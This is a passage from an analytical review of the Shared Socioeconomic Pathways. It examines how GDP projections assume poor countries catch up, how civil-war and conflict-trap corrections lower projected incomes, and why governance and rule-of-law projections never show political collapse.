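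A country with an income of $1,000 per person in 2013 would have about $15,500 per person in 2100 if it grew 3.2% a year, and about $1,090 if it grew 0.1% a year. In this projection, Congo, Zimbabwe and Guinea have the highest growth rates in the world, and nearly all developing countries grow at least as fast as Sweden did in the past.

The comparison between 3.2% and 0.1% somewhat overstates the problem. Buhaug and Vestby chose the twelve countries by their income in 2013, at the end of the historical period, and countries are often poor at the end because they grew slowly. Bangladesh was poorer than Congo in 1970 but is not one of the twelve, because it grew. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which poor countries would stagnate, so 0.1% is too low a benchmark for poor countries in general. The almost flat trend line is better evidence because it is based on countries' income at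 the start of the period, and it still contradicts the projections, in which poor countries grow much faster than rich ones.

The historical record also looks different when countries are weighted by population. Dellink calculated a population-weighted Gini coefficient between countries, a measure of inequality that is zero when all countries have the same average income. It fell from almost 0.8 in 1980 to 0.64 around 2010. The gap between the richest and poorest tenths of countries widened in recent decades if the groups are updated as incomes change, but narrowed if they stay as they were in 1980, when the poorest tenth included India. Buhaug and Vestby's plot gives Burundi and India equal weight. That is the right method for judging what to expect in Burundi, but it hides the improvement in the lives of several hundred million Indians.

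Even on the population-weighted measure, the projected convergence far exceeds past trends. In the early OECD version, the Gini coefficient between countries falls from 0.64 to 0.15 by 2100 in SSP2, the pathway that is supposed to follow historical patterns. It falls to 0.12 in SSP1 and 0.11 in SSP5. The same paper's summary of the SSP2 storyline describes slowly converging incomes and some poor countries left behind, which is hard to reconcile with such a low Gini coefficient.

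IIASA's version of SSP3 is the one projection without convergence. Crespo Cuaresma used population projections in which enrolment rates stay at their 2010 levels, so the share of educated workers in poor countries rises little. This slows growth in his model, where education makes workers more productive and helps a country innovate and adopt technology from abroad. The OECD and Potsdam teams took their education projections from the same source, and Leimbach and colleagues note that average schooling barely increases in SSP3. But in those two models productivity catches up at a speed the modellers set separately, so poor countries gain ground even with little more schooling. Buhaug and Vestby think the IIASA projection comes closest to past trends and could be treated as "business as usual" rather than as the most pessimistic case.

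Their other complaint is about growth disruptions, which are spells of a year or more in which a country's income per person falls. They plotted projected growth against the share of past years with negative growth and found, with the same IIASA exception, that the countries with the most disruptions have especially high projected growth. Repeated crises keep a country poor, which leaves it far below its long-run income level, and the equation projects faster growth the farther below that level a country is. A history of crises therefore raises projected growth unless the modellers also lower the long-run level to reflect it.

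Commodity price shocks, bad fiscal policy, political instability and armed conflict are common causes of disruptions to economic growth, and poor countries suffer them more often. Countries that depend on exports of oil and other raw materials have had many more years of falling income than other countries. War makes a country poorer, and poverty makes war more likely. Buhaug and Vestby cite the economists Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro, who found that forecasters usually assume no such shock will come, rather than averaging a future with a civil war and one without.

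The regression behind Crespo Cuaresma's projections accounts for about 38% of the variation in growth within countries over time. The rest includes booms and slumps, which a smooth projection to 2100 leaves out.

### Replies to the criticism

The modellers were open about these limits. Dellink's conference paper advises humility about century-long projections and warns that natural disasters or military conflict can change incomes for long periods and sometimes permanently alter the growth trend. According to Buhaug and Vestby, the OECD team's published article acknowledges that the GDP projections leave out resource dependence, war and poor governance, although all of these appear in the narratives. But a researcher who downloads the numbers for Congo without reading the articles will not see these warnings.

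Leimbach and colleagues tested their projections against a list of well-known patterns in economic history. One listed pattern is that countries have gathered into a rich group and a poor group, with no evidence of conditional convergence across the world. They report that SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5 do not match this pattern. They call their convergence assumptions "quite strong", but argue that average growth rates fit the historical record. In their view, harsher assumptions, such as decades of negative growth, would either make world income implausibly low or force modellers to choose arbitrarily which regions should fail.

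The point about arbitrary choice has some force, since few economists would want to publish a projection in which Niger stays poor for eighty years. But assuming that every country succeeds is also a choice, and the past supports it no better. Buhaug and Vestby suggest that modellers could tie the risk of disruption to conditions that have accompanied poor growth before, such as dependence on raw materials, weak governance and low social cohesion, and then vary those conditions between pathways, as the narratives already do.

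Defenders can also point to SSP4, in which the poorest countries do fall behind. Leimbach and colleagues mention a rival theory, club convergence, in which countries catch up only with others that began from similar conditions. SSP4 looks rather like this. In the early OECD version, inequality between countries falls for some decades as emerging economies catch up, then rises to about its current level because a large group of very poor countries lags behind. In the Potsdam version, low-income regions grow by 2.3% a year and middle-income regions by 2.7%.

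However, high-income regions grow by only 1.1% a year in that projection, so even the poorest are gaining on the richest. The same is true of the Potsdam version of SSP3, which Leimbach and colleagues describe as a world where incomes diverge. Low-income regions grow by 1.6% a year and high-income ones by 0.6%. At those rates, an income ratio of ten to one in 2010 shrinks to about four to one by 2100, although the gap in dollars widens. Divergence may still describe some of the poorest regions, which fare worse than these averages. Their share of the world's population grows, so more than half of humanity ends the century in countries left behind.

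Buhaug and Vestby themselves raise the possibility that poor countries will do better than they have in the past. Investment in education may make economies less volatile and help countries escape poverty. China and South Korea have caught up quickly. *Global income inequality by 2050* (2025), a World Inequality Lab paper, reports that national incomes converged enough in the 2000s and 2010s to modestly raise the share of global income going to the poorer half of the world's people. The comparison of the twelve countries stops in 2013, so it captures only part of that period.

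This is a good argument for keeping optimistic projections in the set, and Buhaug and Vestby agree that modellers need them. But it doesn't answer the complaint that the range is too narrow, because a future in which Congo grows no faster than it has since 1970 is surely possible. Only one of the fifteen projections allows for poor countries in general failing to catch up, and it is not part of the standard OECD version. A researcher who runs all five standard pathways to cover the full range of futures will therefore miss it.

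### Why harm is harder to estimate than emissions

Buhaug and Vestby conclude that the flaw may matter little for studies of emissions and of the cost of cutting them. The Solow model fits the economies that produce most of the world's output and emissions. Even if Burundi's projected income is ten times too high, projected global emissions hardly change.

An error of that size is serious for studies of harm. The countries most vulnerable to climate change contribute little to it, and how badly they suffer depends heavily on income, which pays for irrigation, clinics and flood defences. A researcher who uses the standard SSP3 figures to estimate hunger or flood deaths in 2090 assumes that Congo and the other poorest countries will have many times their present income. That assumption removes much of their vulnerability before any climate change is added, so the estimate of damage comes out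 too low. Buhaug and Vestby see this risk in existing studies of agriculture, food security and armed conflict that used the projections.

If the poorest countries prosper even in SSP3 and SSP4, comparisons between pathways may also understate how much those countries would gain from moving to SSP1. Buhaug and Vestby worry that this weakens the material case for a sustainable path. This prosperity also blurs the framework's adaptation axis, because SSP3 and SSP4 are supposed to be worlds in which poor societies cannot cope with climate change.

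The claim that emissions projections are unaffected by the problem holds best for the next few decades. By 2100, the poorest regions have a much larger share of the world's population than now, especially in SSP3 and SSP4. If their projected incomes are too high, late-century baseline emissions are probably somewhat too high as well.

### What the 2024 revision kept

The 2024 update of the GDP projections kept the convergence assumption. Dellink, Chateau and colleagues set out to revisit the key assumptions and add new data without changing the storylines, with "No major revision of the methodology". They kept the conditional convergence framework for productivity but changed the rule for how investment rates converge, which they describe as an improvement. They also adopted newer price comparisons between countries and short-term forecasts up to 2028, which reflect recent shocks to the world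 economy.

The OECD team's revised data from February 2024 listed 192 countries but had no projections for Afghanistan, Syria or Venezuela, where war or economic collapse has cut incomes sharply in recent years. The team also stressed that these are staff projections, not official OECD ones, and that it had not consulted member countries about them.

The revised IIASA projections show less catching up, although the method is the same. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024), in *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, re-estimated the model on 171 countries up to 2019 and found lower average income per person in every pathway than in the first version. Their figures are also lower on average than the OECD's. Developing countries converge more slowly because the new population projections include less progress in education, and so fewer educated workers. As in the first version,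 institutions grow more alike at a pace that follows each narrative. The IIASA and OECD teams therefore both still assume by default that poor countries catch up, and disagree mainly about how fast.

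## Civil war added to the growth projections

The standard GDP projections do not include civil wars. Conflict researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, including Hegre, first used the SSPs' figures to forecast how common civil war would be in each pathway. Some years later they modeled the effects in both directions, so that civil wars also lowered incomes.

### Forecasts of civil war along the pathways

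The forecasting method is older than its use with the SSPs. Hegre and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, put every country in one of three states each year: no armed conflict, minor conflict or major conflict. By the usual convention, fighting counts as minor conflict once at least 25 people die in battle in a year, and as major conflict from 1,000 deaths. From data for 1970 to 2009, they estimated how the chance of each state depended on a country's population size, age structure, infant mortality, education, dependence on oil, ethnic divisions and neighbours. Their technique, a multinomial logit model, uses equations of this form:

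ln(P_minor / P_peace) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P_minor is the probability of minor conflict in a given year, and P_peace is the probability of none. Each x is a predictor, such as education, and the matching b measures how strongly that predictor shifts the odds. A second equation covers major conflict. The model is "dynamic", meaning that a country's present state also affects its chances of conflict the next year. A country at war now is much more likely to be at war a year later than a peaceful country with the same education level and population.

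To make a forecast, a computer calculates the three probabilities for every country in the first future year, then uses them to draw one outcome for each country at random. These outcomes affect the next year's probabilities, and the process repeats until the end of the period. After many runs, a country's forecast risk for a year such as 2060 is the share of runs in which it is in conflict that year.

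In *Forecasting Civil Conflict along the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues (2016) fitted a model of civil conflict to data for 1960 to 2013 and used it to forecast the yearly incidence of conflict from 2014 to 2100 along each of the five SSPs. Such forecasts need future values for every predictor that changes over time. The quantified SSPs have no figures for oil dependence, ethnic politics or the quality of government, so the five forecasts can differ only through predictors such as income and education.

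Economic growth lowers the risk of civil war, but it also tends to raise emissions and the cost of cutting them. Hegre and colleagues began with the concern that peace might therefore come with more warming. They found that the pathways with heavy investment in broad social development reduce conflict the most, and that SSP1 is as good for peace as the fossil-fuelled SSP5. The reduction is largest in the least developed countries, where reducing poverty and educating people does much more for world peace than making rich countries richer.

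The income projections help explain the tie between SSP1 and SSP5. Few countries stay poor in either pathway, so a model that links civil war to poverty will forecast little conflict in both.

The larger weakness is that Hegre and colleagues took the optimistic incomes as given, so in their forecast income affects the risk of civil war but civil war never affects income. A Congo with French incomes has a much lower risk of civil war than Congo does today, but it reaches those incomes only because the GDP projection assumes that no civil war slows its growth.

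### The loop between war and income

In what researchers call the conflict trap, war and poverty worsen each other. War can also lead to more war directly. Hegre, Nygård and Ræder (2017), in *Evaluating the scope and intensity of the conflict trap*, list four ways this happens: a conflict continues, recurs after a pause, escalates or spreads to neighbours. They argue that earlier studies underestimated the trap by considering only one of these at a time.

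UNU-WIDER, the UN University's institute for development economics, has estimated how likely conflicts are to continue or return and how much they reduce income. A country in conflict has an 80% chance of still being in conflict a year later. In its first year of peace, it has a 25% chance of going back to war, and about half of countries that leave a conflict return to one within eight years. Each year in conflict lowers growth in income per person by 3 percentage points. After 30 years, a country that entered a conflict is about 20% poorer than it would have been otherwise.

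A conflict with an 80% chance of continuing each year lasts five years on average, and losing 3 points of growth in each of those years would lower income by about 14%. The rest of the 20% loss presumably comes mostly from relapses.

War destroys farms, roads and factories, but much of the damage is indirect. Hegre, Petrova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bias in Economic Models Ignores the Impact of War in Poor Nations* that skilled people leave and weak governments fail to invest in roads and electricity. Fighting in the northeast of Congo slows growth across the whole country, because the government diverts money to security and families flee to safer areas, where they strain schools and clinics.

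Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023), in *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, built the loop into the SSP incomes. A presentation by the same team, *Projecting economic growth in the shadow of armed conflict* (2023), sets out the procedure:

1. They estimated simple models of economic growth and of armed conflict from past data.
2. They simulated each country's income to 2100 twice, once without any conflict and once with simulated conflict.
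3. They calculated how much lower income was in the run with conflict.
4. They subtracted that difference from the OECD's projection for the country.

The loop is in the second step, where a country's income in each simulated year helps set its risk of conflict. If conflict occurs, growth falls, so the country starts the next year poorer than it would have been and at higher risk of conflict. Petrova and colleagues report that their projected incomes without conflict are roughly similar to the OECD's, which makes it more reasonable to subtract a difference found in one model from a projection made with another.

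An example with invented risks shows what the loop adds. A country starts with an income of $1,000 per person, which grows 3% in a year of peace and not at all in a year of war. It spends four years in every ten at war while its income is below $2,000, two years in ten between $2,000 and $4,000, and half a year in ten above $4,000. The risk changes only at the start of each decade.

| Year | Income with no war | Income if the no-war figures set the risk | Income if actual income sets the risk |
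|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $1,810 | $1,430 | $1,430 |
| 40 | $3,260 | $2,160 | $2,030 |
| 60 | $5,890 | $3,620 | $3,260 |
| 80 | $10,640 | $6,340 | $5,470 |
| Years at war | 0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

In the third column, a forecaster bases the risk of war on the optimistic projection, as the 2016 study did, and then subtracts the income lost to the wars. By year 30 the projection has passed $2,000, so the forecaster halves the risk, although the country's income after its wars is only about $1,700. In the last column the country stays in the highest risk band for another decade. It ends up 49% poorer than in the projection, compared with 40% in the third column. Most of the loss comes from the wars themselves, and the loop adds to it.

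Wars occur at random in the simulations by Petrova and colleagues, so a country may have no war in one run and be at war for half the century in another. The published figures are averages across runs, and such an average can describe a future that occurs in almost none of them.

### How large the correction is

When Petrova and colleagues take conflict into account, expected income per person in 2100 is on average 25% lower across countries. The reduction is largest in SSP3 and SSP4, where they expect the most conflict. Petrova and Hegre report that Afghanistan, Niger, Yemen and the Philippines lose 50 to 70% of their potential income. Countries already in conflict tend to have the largest losses through the end of the century.

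The team's presentation gives an average loss of 20 to 30%, in line with the 25%. It also gives an accumulated global impact of 29% under SSP1 and SSP5 and 46% under SSP3 and SSP4, with no explanation of how this measure differs from the average. SSP3 and SSP4 fare worst in both sets of figures, but the 25% is safer to quote.

A rough calculation nearly reproduces the average loss. According to the presentation, internal conflict typically costs a country 2% of GDP a year and affects 15 to 20% of countries in any year. A country in conflict for 17% of the years from 2017 to 2100 has about 14 conflict years, and losing 2% in each leaves it 25% poorer. The average loss therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost of a year of war. Published estimates run from about 1 to 4% of GDP, which would put the loss from the same 14 years between 13 and 44%. The high estimates also seem to exceed the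 total that researchers reach by adding up measured harm to households.

If conflict reduces income by 2% a year, a country loses half of its potential income after about 34 years of conflict and 70% after about 60. Both durations are plausible for Afghanistan, where fighting has gone on for most of the time since 1978. The average loss across all civil wars may overstate the damage in the Philippines, where insurgencies have lasted for decades but stayed mostly in limited areas, and where the economy grew by around 6% a year for much of the 2010s. Hegre and colleagues argue, citing Congo, that violence in one region harms growth even in large countries, but the harm need not be equally great everywhere.

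Even the largest corrections leave most of the optimism in place. If war made the twelve poorest countries 70% poorer in 2100 than the OECD's version of SSP3 projects, their growth would fall from 3.2% to about 1.8% a year, still far above their past rate. This is because the fourth step of the procedure starts from the OECD figures and so keeps their assumption that poor countries catch up. Petrova and colleagues list corruption, kleptocracy (rule by leaders who steal from the state) and armed conflict as political shocks that the OECD model ignores, but the correction covers the first two only to the extent that they accompany war.

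Petrova and Hegre published the corrected incomes as an SSP extension with an online data tool, so anyone can use them. Researchers have to select them, though, because the standard projections remain the default.

### The same question asked about poverty

Average income is a crude measure of how war harms people, because a small fall in income hurts someone just above the poverty line more than someone well above it. In *Blessed are the peacemakers*, Moyer (2023) estimated how many people civil war keeps in poverty or pushes into it. He ran 12 scenarios based on the SSPs for 179 countries, using International Futures, a University of Denver model that links each country's population, economy, education, health and government.

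In Moyer's baseline, 148.2 million more people live in extreme poverty in 2030 than in a scenario with no such conflict from 2022 on. They make up 20.1% of everyone in extreme poverty that year. This implies a total of about 740 million with conflict and 590 million without it, so conflict raises the number by about a quarter. His range for the estimate is wide, from 50.7 to 186.0 million.

| | Petrova and colleagues | Moyer |
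|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Income per person up to 2100 | Number of people in poverty in 2030, 2050 and 2070 |
| Method | Simple models of growth and conflict, simulated together | One large model of many linked systems |
| Comparison | The same simulation without conflict | A scenario in which conflict ends from 2022 |
| Main result | 25% lower on average across countries | 148.2 million more in extreme poverty by 2030 |

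Neither result can be converted into the other. An advantage of Moyer's estimate for 2030 is that it depends little on how fast poor countries catch up over a century. Petrova and colleagues' method is easier to check, because a reader can trace the result to a few quantities, as in the calculation above. In International Futures, a change in conflict also has effects through health, schooling and public spending, which is more realistic but leaves more assumptions to examine.

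Both estimates compare a world with wars to a world without any. This is the right comparison for Petrova and colleagues, because the OECD projection they are correcting contains no wars. Moyer's figure measures the whole burden of civil war, so a peace effort that ended half of the world's conflicts would prevent only part of it.

*Broadly quantifying SSP elements for 188 countries to 2150 in International Futures* (Moyer, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides SSP projections for 188 indicators from one model that covers conflict, governance, health, education and the economy. Because the model already includes conflict, researchers who use these projections don't need to correct the GDP figures for it afterwards, as they would with the OECD's.

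### How far past wars can guide the forecast

All of these projections assume that the factors associated with civil war in the past will remain associated with it in the same way. De Bruin, Hoch and colleagues (2021), in *Projecting long-term armed conflict risk*, doubt that these relationships stay constant. Events such as the fall of the Berlin Wall or the Arab Spring can change the level of conflict for years, and a model fitted to earlier data would not have included them. The researchers also note that local traditions and the formation of group identities are hard or impossible to quantify, that data are poorest in the countries most prone to conflict, and that results can change with the definition of conflict. They still favour making such projections because they see them as a way to help people consider possible futures and prepare for them, and because leaving conflict risk out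 of a scenario assumes a peaceful future.

It is unclear whether poverty itself causes war. In data for 175 countries from 1992 to 2017, poor countries clearly have more civil conflict, but the link with income weakens after controlling for political rights and infant mortality. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of income by studying years when weather hurt an economy. According to *Climate, development, and conflict*, a project description from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), researchers had not been able to establish that such changes in growth cause armed conflict.

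If low income is linked to war mainly because it accompanies weak government, war would still persist and recur, but growth alone would not bring peace. A country that became richer under the same bad government would still face a high risk of war, and the peaceful forecasts for SSP1 and SSP5 would be too optimistic unless government also improved. The narratives for both pathways describe better institutions, so the forecasts could turn out right for a reason that is not in the model.

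The corrected incomes also leave out the effects of warming, as the SSPs do by design. *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates some of them for a high-emissions path in which forcing reaches 7.0 W/m² by 2100. On that path, warming may raise the incidence of conflict in Africa by 5.1 percentage points and add 12.2 points to the share of African countries whose economies shrink over the century. The uncertainty is great, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 13.0 points for the increase in conflict.

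*Projecting armed conflict risk in Africa towards 2050 along the SSP-RCP scenarios* (Hoch, de Bruin and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to project conflict risk within African countries under three SSPs and three levels of warming. PRIO's commentary on the results, *Can we predict climate change impacts on future peace and security?*, concludes that risk up to 2050 probably depends less on changes in climate and water than on how societies develop. The two findings need not conflict, since the projections stop at 2050 and the strongest warming comes later. The projections also use the SSPs' social and economic figures as inputs, so they share the problem of the 2016 forecasts.

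### Wars between states

The long-term projections that de Bruin and colleagues found cover conflict within countries, so they do not forecast wars like Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. More data of the same kind would not help much, because the historical record behind the SSP forecasts begins in 1960 and contains no war between major powers on the scale of either world war. Such a war could also lower incomes in many countries that took no part, through trade, energy and finance. Petrova and colleagues base their estimates on the damage that internal wars do to the countries that have them.

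This is partly because few people have asked for such projections. De Bruin and colleagues note that climate policymakers want long-term model results, while the global security community shows no comparable demand. Governments and armed forces do write long-term scenarios, and probably keep some of them secret, but each serves the interests of one state and cannot replace a shared set.

Moyer (2024), in *A double-edged sword into a plowshare*, took a step towards including relations between states. He ran the quantified SSPs through International Futures to project each country's military spending and its share of the world's material capabilities. He found that a sustainable pathway could destabilise world politics by causing many regional and global power transitions, in which a rising country overtakes the one that had been strongest. Some scholars of international relations think major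 powers are most likely to go to war around these transitions, because the leading state fears decline and the challenger wants influence to match its strength.

This result and the 2016 forecast, in which SSP1 is among the best pathways for peace, can both be true, because the forecast concerns civil war and this result concerns the balance between states. The growth that makes civil war rarer in poor countries also makes some of those countries powerful. Moyer's study projects capabilities and spending but does not forecast fighting, and a transition is not itself a war. Better cooperation between governments might make the transitions peaceful, but in SSP1 that cooperation exists only in the narrative. The transitions also depend partly on the assumption that poorer countries catch up, so there will be fewer transitions if those countries catch up more slowly than the GDP projections imply.

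Moyer urges researchers to build international relations further into the SSPs. Some scenario work outside the SSPs already includes them. Researchers have used the International Futures model to estimate how several geopolitical disruptions, including greater tension between China and the United States, would affect world GDP and extreme poverty. In *Global Power Shifts*, the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation based in Pretoria, uses four global scenarios built partly on the same model: a Sustainable World, a Growth World, a Divided World and a World at War. The first three resemble SSP1, SSP5 and SSP3. The SSPs have no counterpart to the fourth, since even in the SSP3 narrative, war between major countries is only a possible cause of the rivalry.

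## Rule of law and government quality in the scenarios

In the SSP3 narrative, global institutions are weak and several regions become more authoritarian. *Climate futures require politics* (Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues, 2026) brings together the projections that researchers have since made of rule of law, governance and civil conflict along the SSPs. In the SSP3 projections, by contrast, rule of law and governance in the average country stay level or improve up to 2100. Conflict becomes more likely in SSP3 and SSP4, largely because their populations grow fast, but at the end of the century it is still no more common than in recent decades.

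Leininger and colleagues conclude that the SSPs have no suitable worst case for politics, and that scenarios probably make climate action look more feasible than it is. Their averages count every country equally, so progress in some countries could hide collapse in others. But *Interactions between climate change mitigation scenarios and climate democracy* (2025), from the EU-funded RETOOL project, finds that government effectiveness and human development fall in almost no country by 2050 in SSP3.

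### Why the scores cannot collapse

In 2020, Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, published projections of governance for all five pathways. They started from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine the perceptions of businesses, citizens and experts from 31 data sources. The indicators cover six subjects: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. Andrijevic and colleagues averaged the six into one score between 0 and 1, and used data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015 to estimate this equation:

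governance = b₁ × ln(income per person) + b₂ × education + b₃ × gender gap + country effect + year effect + error

Education is the share of people with post-secondary schooling, and the gender gap is the difference between men's and women's average years of school. The country effect is a fixed number for each country that captures whatever keeps its score above or below what its income and schooling would predict. The year effect covers shocks common to all countries. Everything else goes into the error term, including the damage from a coup or civil war in one country.

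The researchers chose these predictors because of modernisation theory, which holds that economic and educational development lead to better rule of law, and because of evidence that corruption is lower where more women are in government. They use the equation to keep governance consistent with the rest of each pathway, and do not claim that it shows cause and effect.

The governance projections to 2100 come from putting each pathway's figures for income, education and the gender gap into the equation. No country's socio-economic development declines in any pathway, even SSP3, so these figures push governance up or leave it roughly where it is. The projections omit the equation's error term, because nobody can predict which country will have a coup in a given year.

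The researchers adjusted the remaining term, the country effect, by hand to fit the narratives. In SSP1, all countries' effects converge by 2130 on the 75th percentile of today's distribution, which means a rise for about three-quarters of countries. They converge on the same level by 2180 in SSP5 and by 2250 in SSP2 and SSP4. In SSP3, they do not converge. The researchers could have made them fall in SSP3 to represent decaying institutions, and the equation would have worked just as well. The lack of a collapse therefore results partly from this choice and partly from rising incomes.

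An example with invented numbers shows that income alone has little effect on the governance score. If b₁ is 0.05, doubling a country's income adds about 0.035 to its score, and halving it subtracts the same amount. Income would have to fall by 86% to lower the score by 0.1. Correcting the GDP projections for civil war, which lowers incomes in 2100 by 25% on average, would reduce the score by only about 0.014. A more realistic GDP projection is therefore unlikely to produce a political breakdown as long as governance depends on income through an equation like this one.

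Andrijevic and colleagues also used some of the less optimistic income projections available, those from IIASA, in which poor countries do not catch up in SSP3. With the OECD's projections, governance in the poorest countries would probably have improved more.

The stagnation of governance in SSP3 is partly defensible. Andrijevic and colleagues summarise governance in that narrative as "ineffective", which fits a country that is badly governed today and no better governed in 2100. Stagnation is harder to reconcile with the regions that become more authoritarian, since voice and accountability would have to fall there.

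### What the projections show

The projections still differ a lot between pathways. Andrijevic and colleagues define governance as weak if a country scores below the 2015 median. In SSP1, almost nobody lives under weak governance by 2050. In SSP2, about 1.5 billion people in about 40 countries do. In SSP3, around 3 billion people do in 2050, or 30% of the world's population, and around 5 billion in 2100. Germany and Japan keep very high scores in every pathway. Countries like Somalia or Nigeria can stagnate in one pathway and reach a score three times as high in another.

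The researchers also used their governance scores to estimate how ready countries will be to adapt to climate change, as measured by a University of Notre Dame index of how well a country can put adaptation investment to use. The index correlates closely with the governance scores (0.93), though partly because governance is one of its components. Even in SSP1 and SSP5, most developing countries barely reach OECD members' current readiness by mid-century, if they reach it at all. Both pathways are supposed to have low challenges to adaptation, but these estimates suggest that some challenges remain.

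The main weakness, which Andrijevic and colleagues acknowledge, is that models of this kind can't easily include a rapid decline in stability like Syria's, which took only a few years. They add that accounting for conflict risk would make deterioration much more likely in SSP3 and SSP4. They also assume that governance responds to income and schooling in the same way in every country. In a later summary for IIASA, Andrijevic (2023) writes that the SSPs were not designed to capture rapid political deterioration and that the projections could therefore be too optimistic.

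The rule-of-law projection comes from a different project. *A sustainable development pathway for climate action within the UN 2030 Agenda* (Soergel 2021) used linked models to test whether the world could meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals along with its climate targets. The models covered 56 indicators across all 17 goals, including the one on peace, justice and strong institutions. For rule of law, the paper used an index of equality before the law and individual liberty from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate countries' political systems.

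IIASA's *Rule of Law* (2023) describes projections that, like those for governance, depend on each pathway's economic and demographic figures and on historical patterns. In SSP1, rule of law improves so much in every region that the modellers call the result potentially unrealistic. The improvement in SSP2 is smaller but would still mean profound changes in several regions. In SSP3, the global level settles at the highest value of recent years. The modellers take these results as a sign that scenarios may underestimate political barriers to climate action.

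Neither projection shows a decline in SSP3, even though they use different indicators from different sources. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculate their political indicators from similar social and economic projections that never decline.

Rule of law also does not affect the rest of the scenario in this kind of exercise. Slides by Soergel (2021) list six sets of interventions that turn current trends into a sustainable pathway: development, resource efficiency, climate mitigation, food and energy, global equity, and equality and poverty alleviation. None of them changes how countries are governed. Yet the package includes paying carbon revenues to poorer households, which requires a government that can collect the money and won't steal it.

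### Democracy in the texts and the numbers

Good government is not necessarily democratic. *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Xexakis, Spatharidou and Bala, 2026) uses the Narrative Policy Framework, a method for studying how policy narratives work, and finds that few of the storylines centre on participation, accountability or justice. RETOOL's report, which used the same approach, names SSP1 as a rare example that does.

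Xexakis and colleagues compared the storylines with the numerical indicators and found that the two diverge. The size of the divergence depends partly on the indicator. The governance score averages voice and accountability with government effectiveness, so a state that became both more efficient and more repressive might keep the same score. This matters most for SSP4, where institutions work well for an elite and badly for everyone else. The projections of Andrijevic and colleagues place SSP4 between SSP2 and SSP3, because a single national score doesn't measure who benefits.

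Xexakis and colleagues examined the scenarios assessed in AR6 and found that regions with high scores on democracy-related indicators tend to do well at cutting emissions. They note that this matches real-world evidence. This is weak evidence about the effect of democracy, though, because the models behind those scenarios mostly have no variable for political institutions. High-scoring regions also tend to be rich, and the models probably assign them larger cuts for economic and technical reasons.

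### How weak government limits emission cuts

An IAM normally calculates the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit, assuming that every government can impose whatever carbon price that requires. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, replaced this assumption with one based on the quality of government and ran eight IAMs to see how much difference it made.

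One study averaged the government effectiveness scores from Andrijevic and colleagues' projections for each world region, weighted by population. Each region's score set a ceiling on its carbon price and on how fast it could cut carbon dioxide emissions in a year. The limits on emissions cuts also drew on how fast countries had reduced sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. As a region's government improves, its ceilings rise. Peak warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted before the world reaches net zero, so slower cuts lead to a higher peak.

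Adding institutional limits lowered the most ambitious scenarios' chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C from about 50% to between 5 and 45%, depending on the model and the other assumptions. The table shows how the results change when the researchers freeze government effectiveness at its 2020 level or vary the limits on technology and the demand for energy.

| Government effectiveness | Technology and energy demand | Chance of staying below a peak temperature |
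|---|---|---|
| Sets no limit | Cheapest path | About 50% for 1.6°C |
| Improves as projected | Limits on technology, no extra help from lower demand | About 40% or about 75% for 1.8°C, depending on the model |
| Improves as projected | Looser limits on technology, lower demand, or both | 15–50% for 1.6°C |
| Frozen at 2020 level | Limits on technology, no extra help from lower demand | 30–50% for 2.0°C |
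| Frozen at 2020 level | Looser limits and lower demand | 40–55% for 1.8°C |

Limits on technology alone had much less effect, and nearly all models still reached the 1.6°C range. The researchers call the institutional limits the most important of those they studied.

The limits also shift more of the emissions cuts to well-governed regions. Bertram and colleagues ran scenarios that hold total emissions to an amount consistent with staying below 2°C. When they capped carbon prices in badly governed regions, most models needed prices in the best-governed regions to be two to three times as high as on the cheapest path. Adding limits on technology raised this to three to four times. If people in rich countries used less energy and more machines ran on electricity, prices in the best-governed regions only doubled.

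These figures depend on Bertram and colleagues' own rule, which they based on evidence, but nobody knows what carbon price a government with a given score can sustain. The carbon price in the models also stands for all kinds of climate policy, including regulation and subsidies. A weak government may need to do less where solar power is already the cheapest option. The results are most useful as a comparison with the cheapest path, which in effect treats every government as equally capable.

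Bertram and colleagues also leave out political breakdown. Their "pessimistic" setting keeps governance at its 2020 level until 2100, and government doesn't get worse in any region in any of their scenarios. A region whose states fell apart in the 2040s would presumably have lower ceilings than any in the study. But its economy would also shrink, and its emissions with it, so the effect on global temperature is hard to guess. The breakdown would much more predictably harm people who need flood defences and clinics.

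### The proposed repair

Leininger and colleagues attribute the gap to researchers working within their own disciplines and to political scientists taking little interest in modelling the global future. Their proposals address both problems. In the short term, they want the AR7 volumes on adaptation and mitigation to include a systematic review of how political factors help or hinder climate policy. They also want a public inventory of political concepts and indicators, so that scenario builders can see what is available.

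In the longer term, Leininger and colleagues propose simulations in which politics, the economy and the climate affect one another. For example, a rise in fuel prices might set off protests that lead a government to weaken its climate policy. They would also use expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists, to write detailed narratives of possible political futures, including wars and geopolitical tension. Several teams would then model the same political scenarios and compare results. For this work, they want more "translators", quantitative political scientists with whom modellers are willing to collaborate.

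Some of the people who built the SSPs support the idea. Kriegler, van Vuuren and van Ruijven, who helped write the original narratives, co-wrote a longer 2024 paper, *Climate Futures are Political Futures*, with Leininger, Buhaug and 17 others. Part of the work has begun. The German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS) and the Potsdam Institute are building a model of political institutions up to 2100, in a project that runs from 2026 to 2028, according to IDOS's *Political Futures in Climate Scenarios (PoliClim)*. They plan to link the model to REMIND, Potsdam's IAM, to study questions such as how institutions affect the conditions for investing in renewable energy.

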